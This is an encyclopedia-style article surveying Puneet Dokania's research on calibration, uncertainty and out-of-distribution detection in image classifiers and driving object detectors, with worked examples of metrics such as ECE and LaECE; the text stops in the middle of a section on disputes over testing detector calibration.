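# Puneet Dokania's research on reliable and trustworthy machine learning

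## Dokania's work and the problem of reliable predictions

Puneet K. Dokania is a machine learning researcher at the University of Oxford and at Five AI, a British company that makes software for automated driving and belongs to the German supplier Bosch. Much of Dokania's published work concerns how neural networks fail. These models, which learn a task from examples, can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, make more mistakes when conditions change, or give an ordinary-looking answer to an input unlike anything in their training data. With students and colleagues, Dokania has studied these failures in image classifiers and in the object detectors that driving systems use. A 2024 paper examined safety fine-tuning, the further training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

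### Career and research

On a personal web page, Dokania lists a 2012 master's thesis on predicting lane changes in driving. From October 2012 to March 2016, Dokania did a doctorate under M. Pawan Kumar and Nikos Paragios in a joint group of the French computer science institute INRIA and the engineering school CentraleSupélec. The doctorate was on structured prediction, a family of methods for predicting many linked quantities at once, such as the labels of all the pixels in an image.

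Dokania is a senior researcher at Oxford in the Torr Vision Group, which Philip Torr leads. Dokania's post at Five AI dates back to at least 2020, when *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) listed the company as one of Dokania's two affiliations. By 2023 Dokania was Director of Research there, according to the conference slides for *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Dokania, Oksuz and Joy). By early 2026 Dokania was also Bosch's global lead on foundation models for driving, which are large models that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. These are vision-language-action models, which Bosch says link visual and linguistic information to help a car interpret complicated traffic.

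Bosch bought Five AI in 2022. The two companies signed the deal at the beginning of April for an undisclosed price, according to AP's *Germany’s Bosch buys British automated driving startup Five* (12 April 2022). Bosch said the deal still needed approval from the antitrust authorities. Five AI then had about 140 employees and worked mainly on a cloud platform for developing and testing self-driving software. A later company announcement, which the British automated-mobility body Zenzic published, also dates the acquisition to 2022 and describes Five AI as wholly owned by Bosch.

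Reliable and trustworthy machine learning is one strand of Dokania's research. Dokania's page lists the calibration work under "NN Robustness", alongside headings for incremental learning (teaching a network new tasks without erasing old ones), pruning, and generative models, among others. The bibliography site ML Anthology lists 33 publications, all co-authored. Many of the co-authors were doctoral students at the time. For example, Dokania formally co-supervised Jishnu Mukhoti and Viveka Kulharia, who were joint first authors on the 2020 calibration paper.

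On 3 October 2023, Dokania taught the calibration session of *The Many Faces of Reliability of Deep Learning for Real-World Deployment*, a half-day tutorial at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in Paris. According to the programme (ICCV, 2023), separate research communities had each studied a few failure modes on their own, and the tutorial would discuss them together. Dokania's slides, *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2023), list common explanations for these failures, such as excess capacity, poor regularisation and too little data, then suggest a simpler one: "Perhaps because we didn't ask them to be robust?" On this account, researchers had mostly designed networks for high accuracy on fairly small datasets under controlled conditions.

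The last slide briefly describes the reliability of large language models as an open problem. It predicts that, without proper penetration testing and reliability certificates, these models will most likely stay out of safety-critical uses. This is the closest the slides come to a view on AI risk. They take no position on catastrophic risk or on how fast AI should develop.

### Why accuracy is not enough

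Accuracy is an average over a test set, but a car deciding whether to brake needs to know how likely its prediction is to be right for the image in front of it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use this case to motivate *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They argue that if the network that detects pedestrians cannot predict with confidence whether something is in the way, the car should rely more on its other sensors. This only works if the network is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low.

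The exact probability a network reports can determine whether a car brakes. If hitting a pedestrian counts as fifty times worse than braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. If the network reports 1% in situations where a pedestrian is present 5% of the time, the car drives on when it should have braked. The network's most likely answer, "no pedestrian", is still right 95% of the time in these situations, so a test of accuracy would reveal little of the problem.

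The opening talk of the ICCV (2023) tutorial listed requirements for a safe model. The model should be accurate across its intended domain, including rare cases, and robust to disturbances. It should also assess its confidence in each prediction and decline to predict when that confidence is too low. These requirements cover only perception. Yang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Efficient Autonomous Driving Systems*, also calls for fault tolerance and systematic testing, and looks for cases where the software responds too slowly, which matters because even a well-calibrated prediction cannot help a car brake if it arrives too late.

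### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a classifier gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of them should be correct. Written as a condition, with ŷ for the predicted class, y for the true one and p̂ for the confidence:

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because very few predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual substitute is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Within each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

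ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin.

In an example with 100 predictions, 60 have a confidence of 0.9, and 48 of these are right, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.6, and 24 are right, so the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%.

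Because ECE takes absolute values, a score of 6% could mean that a model is either overconfident or underconfident. Most predictions of a trained network also fall into the highest-confidence bins, which therefore dominate the result. For this reason, Mukhoti and colleagues also report a variant whose bins all hold the same number of predictions. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose the forty predictions at 0.6 were twenty daylight images, all classified correctly, and twenty images in fog, of which the network got four right. The total is still 24 and the gap is still 0, though the confidence is far too low for the daylight images and far too high for those in fog. In the 2023 slides, Dokania distinguishes this common notion, "confidence calibration", from a stricter "probability calibration", and gives the example of a classifier with 70% accuracy that meets only the first standard.

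Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day did badly even by the looser standard. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%. An older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85% on the same images but classified them less accurately. For most of their datasets and models, the ECE was between 4% and 10%. They linked the problem to larger models and weaker regularisation (the techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely), but said they could not claim that these were the cause.

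### Temperature scaling

Dokania's collaborators have worked both on training methods that produce better confidence from the start, focal loss among them, and on post-hoc calibration, which corrects the scores of a finished model with a function fitted on held-out data. Temperature scaling is the standard post-hoc method. A classifier first computes a raw score zₖ for each class k, then turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Temperature scaling divides every score by one positive number T before that second step:

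pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With T = 2 they flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. With T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.87. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay as they were. To find T, an engineer takes labelled data that the network did not train on and picks the value that gives the true labels the highest probability. (Chatbots have a temperature setting that works by the same formula, but there people usually set it by hand, to vary the text.)

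Temperature scaling works surprisingly well for a method with one parameter. It cut the calibration error that Guo and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which is more flexible and has thousands of parameters, overfitted the held-out data and raised the error to 25.49%. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) still call temperature scaling the most popular calibration method, and trace its first use to a 1958 statistical test by D. R. Cox. They also warn that if the held-out set is so small that the classifier makes no mistakes on it, the fitting procedure drives T towards zero and leaves the model more overconfident than before.

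A single temperature moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction. The top class's probability equals 1 / Σₖ exp(−dₖ / T), where dₖ is the top score minus the score of class k. Raising T makes each term with a positive dₖ larger, so the sum grows and the confidence falls for every input whose scores are not all tied. Mattei and Loureiro prove the stronger result that the whole distribution spreads out.

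The earlier example of 100 predictions shows this drawback. With two classes, a temperature of about 1.58 lowers the confidence of the sixty overconfident predictions from 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it also lowers that of the other forty from 0.6, which was correct, to about 0.56. ECE falls from 6% to about 1.5%, and no other temperature gives a lower ECE. If 32 of those forty had been right, their confidence would have needed to rise to 0.8 while that of the sixty fell, and no single temperature can do both.

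Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, a group that included Dokania, started from this limit. They plotted how much each CIFAR-10 image (a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100) contributed to the calibration error of a standard network, and found that the contributions varied widely. Their answer was to compute a separate temperature for each image:

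- The original classifier stays fixed. A second model, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress the classifier's internal features into a space where each class forms its own cluster.
- A small network takes as input how well the image fits each cluster, and outputs T.
- Fitting on held-out data pushes T down where the classifier was right and up where it was wrong.

The approach is based on a pattern that Joy and colleagues saw in plots of that space. Images with little calibration error tended to be near the middle of their cluster, while misclassified images tended to be far from it. The researchers didn't learn T together with the classifier because a network gets nearly all its training images right by the end of training, which would leave almost no errors from which to learn when confidence should drop.

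*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) builds on this idea but replaces the extra networks with two fitted numbers, a and b. It sets the temperature to T = a(1 − q) + b, where q is the rank of the prediction's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If b is below 1 and a + b is above 1, the method raises the confidence of the most confident predictions and lowers that of the least confident. Two parameters are therefore enough to vary the correction, but two images with the same confidence must still get the same correction, whatever they show.

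### Changed conditions and unknown objects

All of this assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the model will receive in use. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data in use. In one common form, covariate shift, the inputs change but the classes stay the same, as when a car trained in clear weather drives into fog. Temperature scaling does not correct for this. Suppose 80% of a group of predictions were right in clear weather, and T brought their confidence to 0.8. If fog reduces their accuracy to 60% but the raw scores stay the same, the confidence remains at 0.8. Mukhoti and colleagues list the failure under shift among the method's known drawbacks, citing earlier experiments by other researchers. In USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, Aydemir, an engineer who works on autonomous trucks, reports overconfidence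 in fog, in poor light and where objects are partly hidden, and calls the overall gain from temperature scaling "quite limited".

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is of a kind that the training data did not cover, such as an image with none of the known object classes. A cat-and-dog classifier given a picture of a lorry must still divide 100% between "cat" and "dog", so its confidence is at least 50% even though both answers are wrong. Researchers therefore look for a score that can separate such inputs from familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) used the simplest candidate, the top class's probability, and treated a low value as a warning.

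Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more uncertain than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose three familiar images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD images have 0.3 and 0.6. The OOD image has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

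AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. In slides from 2023, Dokania asks for accuracy and calibration on familiar data, and for uncertainty that grows as inputs move away from it. AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for raising an alarm, which is hard to choose in driving because truly unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 100 images in 100,000 are OOD, and a threshold catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The system then raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones.

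## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers suit controlled experiments because researchers can train two networks on the same images with the same settings, change only one thing, such as the loss function, and attribute a large difference in calibration to that change. The result applies to the datasets and disturbances in the experiment and is much weaker evidence about shifts outside it.

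### How training makes a network overconfident

The usual training loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1, so training can keep lowering it even after the network classifies every training image correctly. Reaching p = 1 would require infinitely large raw scores, and larger weights produce larger scores.

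Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs (passes through the training data). After epoch 150, when they cut the learning rate tenfold, the average cross-entropy on test images began to rise. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, since the loss on correctly classified ones kept falling. Calibration error rose at the same time, as the network became more confident in all its answers, right or wrong. By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, but further training continued to move images into the highest confidence bin.

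Dokania and his colleagues also trained a much simpler model, with two weights and two classes, on data with 10% of the labels flipped. Cross-entropy and their alternative, focal loss, produced the same boundary between the classes, but the weights grew much larger under cross-entropy. Nearly all the mistakes under cross-entropy had a confidence above 90%, while those under focal loss had far lower confidence. Because the boundary was the same, the difference in confidence must come from the size of the weights.

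### Focal loss

Focal loss dates from 2017 work on object detection. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network gets an example right:

L = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the factor reduces the image's loss to a thousandth of its cross-entropy value.

Mukhoti and colleagues give two reasons why this should help calibration. The first is a bound:

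L ≥ KL(q‖p̂) − γH(p̂)

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the predicted probabilities p̂ are from the true label q. H is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The bound follows from the inequality (1 − p)^γ ≥ 1 − γp, which holds for γ ≥ 1. It suggests that minimizing focal loss favors predictions that both fit the labels closely and are spread out. But the bound is loose, so it alone does not prove that training will raise the entropy. At p = 0.9 and γ = 3, for example, the focal loss is about 0.0001, while the right-hand side is −0.18 or lower.

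The argument from gradients is firmer. For the last layer of the network, the gradient of focal loss is the gradient of cross-entropy times

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

For a confident, correct prediction, g(0.9, 3) = 0.001 + 0.003, or about 0.004. For a badly wrong one, g(0.1, 5) = 0.59 + 0.76, or about 1.35. Confident examples therefore contribute almost nothing to the weight updates, while the hardest ones contribute more than they would under cross-entropy. Measurements on ResNet-50 fit this account. The last-layer weights were larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy early in training, but became smaller between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network became miscalibrated.

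Too large a γ would stall learning while the predictions were still ambiguous, since at γ = 7, g is already close to zero at p = 0.5. The group recommends setting γ to 5 for examples where p is below 0.2 and to 3 for all others. Kimura and Naganuma (2024), in *Geometric Insights into Focal Loss*, later derived the same entropy bound and argued that focal loss reduces the curvature of the loss surface. They conjecture that curvature and calibration are linked, and support this with numerical experiments.

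### What focal loss achieved

The table compares cross-entropy with the per-example version of focal loss. Each cell gives the ECE before and then after temperature scaling.

| Task and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4% / 1.4% | 1.6% / 1.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5% / 3.4% | 4.5% / 2.0% | 23.3% | 23.2% |
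| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes), ResNet-50 | 15.3% / 5.5% | 1.8% / 1.8% | 49.8% | 49.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text), convolutional network | 17.9% / 2.4% | 6.9% / 2.2% | 26.7% | 28.0% |
| SST (film reviews), Tree-LSTM | 7.4% / 2.6% | 9.2% / 1.8% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the advantage of focal loss is 13 percentage points before temperature scaling and 1.4 points after it. An engineer can therefore get most of the benefit of focal loss by fitting one number, the temperature, after training. The remaining gain matters partly because a high temperature lowers confidence in correct answers. After scaling, a 110-layer network trained with cross-entropy had more than 99% confidence in its predictions for 11.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. With focal loss the share was 31.1%, and 99.7% of those predictions were right.

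An alternative is to stop training early, since the problem begins around epoch 150. When Mukhoti and colleagues kept the cross-entropy network with the best calibration on held-out data, from epoch 151, its ECE was 1.7%, but its test error was 7.3% instead of 5.0%. The equivalent focal loss network had an ECE of 0.9% and a test error of 5.5%.

The results on text are weaker. On SST, focal loss made calibration worse before temperature scaling, and the best temperature was 0.7, which means the network had become underconfident. With γ fixed at 3, the ECE was 16%. On English-to-German translation, focal loss with γ = 1 cut the ECE from 10.2% to 1.7%, but the standard score for translation quality barely changed, from 26.3 to 26.4.

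The Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true label, came closest to matching focal loss. Focal loss usually had the lower ECE, but the group's confidence intervals for the two often overlapped. In one test of OOD detection, ResNet-110 networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to flag SVHN images (photographs of house numbers). The Brier loss reached an AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 90.8% for the per-example focal loss and 96.7% for focal loss with γ fixed at 3. Cross-entropy scored 61.7% with this network and 96.8% with a wider one. Such large differences between architectures make it hard to draw conclusions about a loss function from one network.

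### A temperature for each image

Joy and colleagues' adaptive method, presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, sets a temperature for each image based on how well it fits the class clusters. In the 2022 preprint, a wide 28-layer network had an ECE of 5.8% on CIFAR-100 without correction, 3.8% with a single temperature and 3.0% with adaptive temperatures. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet were 8.9%, 7.6% and 4.5%. Some gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-50 had an ECE of 1.4% ± 0.4 with a single temperature and 1.1% ± 0.6 with adaptive temperatures.

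The temperatures looked sensible. When the researchers moved step by step from the average features of a car to those of a bird, the temperature rose in between. Between cat and dog it stayed high throughout, perhaps because an image halfway between the two is plausible. Adaptive scaling also preserved the network's ability to set aside its likely mistakes, while using a single temperature slightly reduced that ability.

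CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are harder tests, which apply 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10-C, adaptive scaling reduced ResNet-50's ECE to 10.9%, compared with 12.7% for a single temperature. On CIFAR-100-C, the two methods nearly tied, at 11.7% and 11.8%. These errors are still large. The module that chose the temperatures was trained only on clean images. Adaptive scaling also doesn't help every network. For a wide network that the group trained with the Brier loss on CIFAR-10, ECE measured with equal numbers of samples in each bin was 1.5% without scaling, 1.6% with adaptive scaling and 1.9% with a single temperature.

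Later researchers, including those behind the quantile method, kept the aim and simplified the machinery. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, object that earlier adaptive methods, including the one by Joy and colleagues, mostly estimate an image's difficulty indirectly. They use the margin m, the gap between the two highest raw scores. For K classes and a target confidence c above one half, with S = 1/c − 1, the temperature must satisfy

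m / log((K − 1)/S) ≤ T ≤ m / log(1/S)

With ten classes, a margin of 4 and a target of 0.8, T must be between about 1.1 and 2.9, a range that can't be worked out from the highest score alone.

Guo, Tao and colleagues also object to how Joy and colleagues fitted the temperatures, which was to minimise cross-entropy by making the true labels as likely as possible. They trained their own temperature network that way on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Between epochs 30 and 80, cross-entropy fell by 15% but ECE rose by 8%. This shows that minimising cross-entropy can worsen calibration, though they ran the experiment on their own network, not the cluster-based one. They replaced cross-entropy with a smooth measure of calibration error, and report state-of-the-art calibration with as few as 50 held-out images. They also call training methods such as focal loss inconvenient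 for existing models, which would need retraining.

### RegMixup

Mixup is an older training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". The proportion λ follows a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α makes most blends almost entirely one image, and a large α makes most of them close to half and half.

Mixup raises accuracy, and earlier work had credited it with reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, found the opposite. A network that almost never trains on an unblended image learns to spread its probability on everything, so its uncertainty no longer separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Their remedy, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference, adds the ordinary loss on clean images back in:

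L = CE(clean image) + η CE(blended image)

CE is cross-entropy, and η = 1 worked well. When training also included clean images, the α that gave the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.3 to 20, which made most blends close to half and half. These blends resemble no real class, and their split labels train the network to be uncertain about such inputs. The group tested this with 1,000 pairs of images, each blended in 20 proportions. Entropy was low near both pure images and high in between, whereas Mixup had raised it nearly everywhere.

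These are the results for a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted images | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.1% | 76.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 96.7% | 90.2% |

Training with RegMixup took about 1.5 times as long as with plain cross-entropy, but prediction took no extra time. The gains were smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 76.6% to 77.7%. On ImageNet-O, a set of images from classes outside the standard 1,000, AUROC rose from 56.0% to 57.1%, which is not much better than guessing. After temperature scaling, RegMixup had the best calibration in 12 of 17 settings. The exceptions included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, on which the wide network's calibration error was 9.1% with RegMixup and 7.9% with Mixup.

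AugMix, which distorts images at random during training, classified 90.0% of the corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than RegMixup. But on CIFAR-10.2, a test set with natural shifts, RegMixup was more accurate, with 88.1% against AugMix's 85.9%. Pinto, Yang and colleagues suggest that AugMix's distortions prepare a network for the synthetic corruptions, though the two are not identical. A good score on corrupted images may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of change.

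### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, while a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses self-attention to relate each patch to all the others. By 2022 most comparisons had found transformers more robust. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared a small transformer with a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy. They found the two equally robust to adversarial attacks when both were suitably trained, but considered self-attention the key to robustness on images that differed from the training data.

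At the European Conference on Computer Vision, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) presented *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*. They argued that earlier comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers had used outdated convolutional networks, or had weakened the transformers so that both were trained the same way. They compared 13 models in their standard form, including models from ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional family that borrows design choices from transformers.

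One experiment tested whether self-attention keeps a network from taking shortcuts. The researchers joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. A network could use either half to tell the two classes apart. When the researchers randomised the photographs, accuracy stayed at almost 100% for 12 of the 13 models and at 96% for the other, a large transformer. When they randomised the digits, accuracy fell to between 48% and 53%, about the level of guessing. Networks with and without self-attention had relied almost entirely on the digits, which were easier to learn.

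The best convolutional network detected ImageNet-O images with an AUROC of 90.0%, and the best transformer with 90.6%. Earlier papers had reported a large gap, partly because they used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of OOD images in the test and on which group counts as "positive". By that measure, a small convolutional network scored 23% and the large transformer 65%. With the labels swapped, the same two models scored 90% and 98%. AUROC stays the same either way, so the authors prefer it unless one kind of mistake matters more in the application. Driving, where unfamiliar scenes are rare, could well be such a case.

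No model was clearly the best calibrated. A small transformer had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary ImageNet images, 1.4%, but its ECE was 22.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The largest ConvNeXt had ECEs of 2.4% and 7.5% on the same two datasets. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, 12 of the 13 models had lower confidence on correct predictions than on wrong ones, even though several of them had an ECE of about 3%. This is puzzling because a low ECE normally means that more confident predictions are right more often. Both results can hold only if a model's confidence barely varied.

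Most of the tests used ready-made models with different training histories, so they cannot isolate the effect of the architecture. Preparing the images differently also raised one older convolutional network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11% to 27%. Still, the results undercut the claim that robustness requires self-attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) supports the same conclusion by presenting design changes that let convolutional networks match or outperform transformers on shifted data.

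### Harder tests for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can look better than it is if the test images are easy to spot. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) warned that the outliers a detector meets in use may differ from those used to build it, and proposed a test with three datasets. By 2022 there was also little room left to improve on the standard tests. A vision transformer had reached an AUROC of over 99.5% at telling CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

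In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin, Dokania and colleagues (2022) called the choice of dataset pairs used to test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection arbitrary. They separated how an image looks from what it shows. "Near OOD" images look like the training data but belong to none of its classes, while "shifted" images look different but keep their class. They trained image generators to produce both kinds from the training set alone, and later presented the work at a 2023 ICCV workshop.

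To judge whether a generated image still belonged to a known class, the researchers measured disagreement within a group of classifiers, calculated as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. If one of two classifiers gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, the disagreement is log 2, or about 0.69. If both give each class a probability of one half, the disagreement is zero because their predictions match, even though the image is ambiguous. For near OOD images, the generator keeps the visual difference from the training data small and the disagreement large. For shifted images, it does the reverse.

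Detectors did worse on the new images. The AUROC of a large vision transformer was 91.4% on ImageNet-O and 84.7% on the near OOD images. Its ECE was 22.8% on the shifted images, compared with 2.4% on ordinary photographs and 15.0% on sketches. Training a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 to assign equal probabilities to all classes on the near OOD images raised its AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet, which it had not seen, from 79.5% to 84.4%.

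The method itself creates part of the difficulty. The generator for shifted images favours pictures that classifiers confidently agree on, which the paper gives as a reason for the high ECE. Other networks, not people, confirmed that the shifted images kept their class. Many near-OOD images are jumbled patches of familiar objects, which a car's camera is unlikely to capture.

The paper's boldest claim is that researchers might not need a separate OOD dataset, because models ranked in broadly the same order on the generated images as on the standard ones. This argument assumes that the standard tests predict real-world performance, yet the paper itself calls those tests arbitrary. The debate has since moved beyond the choice of images, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) criticizes the detectors themselves.

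## Tests of object detectors for automated driving

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, an object detector has to find every object, draw a box around each one, and give each box a class and a confidence. A car needs the position as much as the class. If a detector correctly labels a pedestrian but puts the box too far to the left, the car may plan a path through the spot where the person is standing, so high confidence in that detection would be misleading.

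### Confidence in a class and a position

Researchers measure how well a predicted box fits the true box by their intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 2 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5.

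Precision is the share of detections that are correct. The most common calibration measure for detectors, the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), is ordinary ECE with precision in place of accuracy. It therefore treats a box with an IoU of 0.51 the same as a perfect one. In their 2023 paper on self-aware detectors, Dokania and colleagues proposed the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE) instead. For each class, it is

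LaECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |confⱼ − precisionⱼ × IoUⱼ|

The notation is the same as for ECE, except that n is the number of detections of one class and IoUⱼ is the mean IoU of the correct detections in bin j. The final score is the average over all classes, which keeps common classes from dominating it.

Suppose a bin holds 100 detections with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 are correct, with a mean IoU of 0.75. The bin's calibration error is 0 under D-ECE but 0.2 under LaECE, which compares 0.8 with 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Because LaECE multiplies precision by mean IoU, a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 could mean that every detection is correct but the boxes fit loosely, or that the boxes fit perfectly but 40% of the detections are false. A car might need to respond differently in the two cases.

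LaECE is also easy to lower without improving the detector. Many detectors output up to 100 boxes per image, although images in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, contain about seven labelled objects on average. When the researchers added one-pixel boxes with zero confidence, LaECE fell, because a useless box with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated. Average precision (AP), the usual accuracy score, did not change. The researchers therefore discarded low-confidence boxes before measuring calibration, and measured accuracy with an error score that counts missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes.

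### The self-aware detection benchmark

A "self-aware" detector, in the benchmark's sense, must decide whether to accept or reject each image, give calibrated detections for the images it accepts, and withstand corruption such as fog, noise and blur. The benchmark has a general version, with detectors trained on COCO, and a driving version, with detectors trained on the street scenes of nuImages. Each version has three kinds of test image:

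- 45,000 images with familiar kinds of object, taken from a different dataset than the training images. The detector should accept these.
- Three corrupted copies of each of those images, at increasing strength. The detector should accept the two milder copies, but may reject the strongest without penalty, since too little of the scene may remain visible.
- 110,000 OOD images with none of the known object classes. The detector should reject these.

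Detectors give a confidence for each box but not for the image as a whole. The researchers defined a box's uncertainty as 1 minus its confidence and tried several ways of combining these values. For Faster R-CNN, an established detector, averaging the uncertainties of the three most certain boxes gave an AUROC of 94.1%. Averaging over all the boxes gave 84.1%, probably because most of them were noise. Summing the uncertainties gave 20.9%, far worse than guessing, likely because an image full of familiar objects produces more boxes and so a larger total.

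An ordinary detector separates OOD images well, even though image classifiers are often overconfident on them. Dokania and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. A detector also trains on regions that contain no object, which can outnumber the regions with objects by about 1,000 to 1, so it learns to give low confidence to most regions. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs has no class for images that contain neither.

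The result depends heavily on the OOD images. Faster R-CNN's AUROC was 99.8% on house numbers and 97.6% on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, but only 83.7% on everyday scenes, which were closest to its training data. In the driving version, the AUROC on everyday scenes was 95.2%. But this is weak evidence about the unfamiliar objects a car would encounter, because the test images did not show such objects on a road.

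The researchers needed a threshold to turn the uncertainty into a decision. They had no OOD images for choosing one, so they made substitutes by blanking out the labelled objects in ordinary validation images. They then calibrated the detectors with linear regression, using the IoU as the target for each correct detection and zero for each false one. On the driving test images, this calibration cut Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 26.5% to 9.8%.

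The combined score is the harmonic mean of three results. Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, did best in the general version. It scored 88.9 for accepting and rejecting images, 41.7 for accuracy and calibration on familiar images, and 29.6 for the same two qualities on corrupted ones:

3 / (1/88.9 + 1/41.7 + 1/29.6) = 43.5

The ordinary average would be 53.4. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the weakest results. The researchers wanted this because a safety-critical system needs all three qualities. The best driving detector scored 44.7. The researchers wrote that the performance "does not seem to be convincing" and urged extra care before deploying such models in safety-critical applications.

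Poor accuracy contributes more to the low score than poor calibration. Deformable DETR's calibration error (LaECE) rose from 16.4% on familiar images to 17.9% on corrupted ones, while its accuracy error rose from 72.3% to 81.9%. The accuracy error was 55.9% on COCO's validation images, so moving to another collection of photographs raised it more than corruption did. After calibration, the confidence scores matched the quality of the detections fairly well, but many detections were still wrong or badly placed, and calibration could not recover objects that the detector had missed.

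### The dispute over how to test calibration

A year later, Kuzucu, Oksuz, Dokania and colleagues argued in *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (2024) that the field's usual tests had led to wrong conclusions. Several recent papers had proposed train-time methods, which add a term to the training loss to improve calibration. Focal loss similarly improves the calibration of classifiers by changing the loss itself. These papers reported that their methods beat temperature scaling, the only post-hoc method they compared against. Kuzucu and colleagues found several faults in the comparison.

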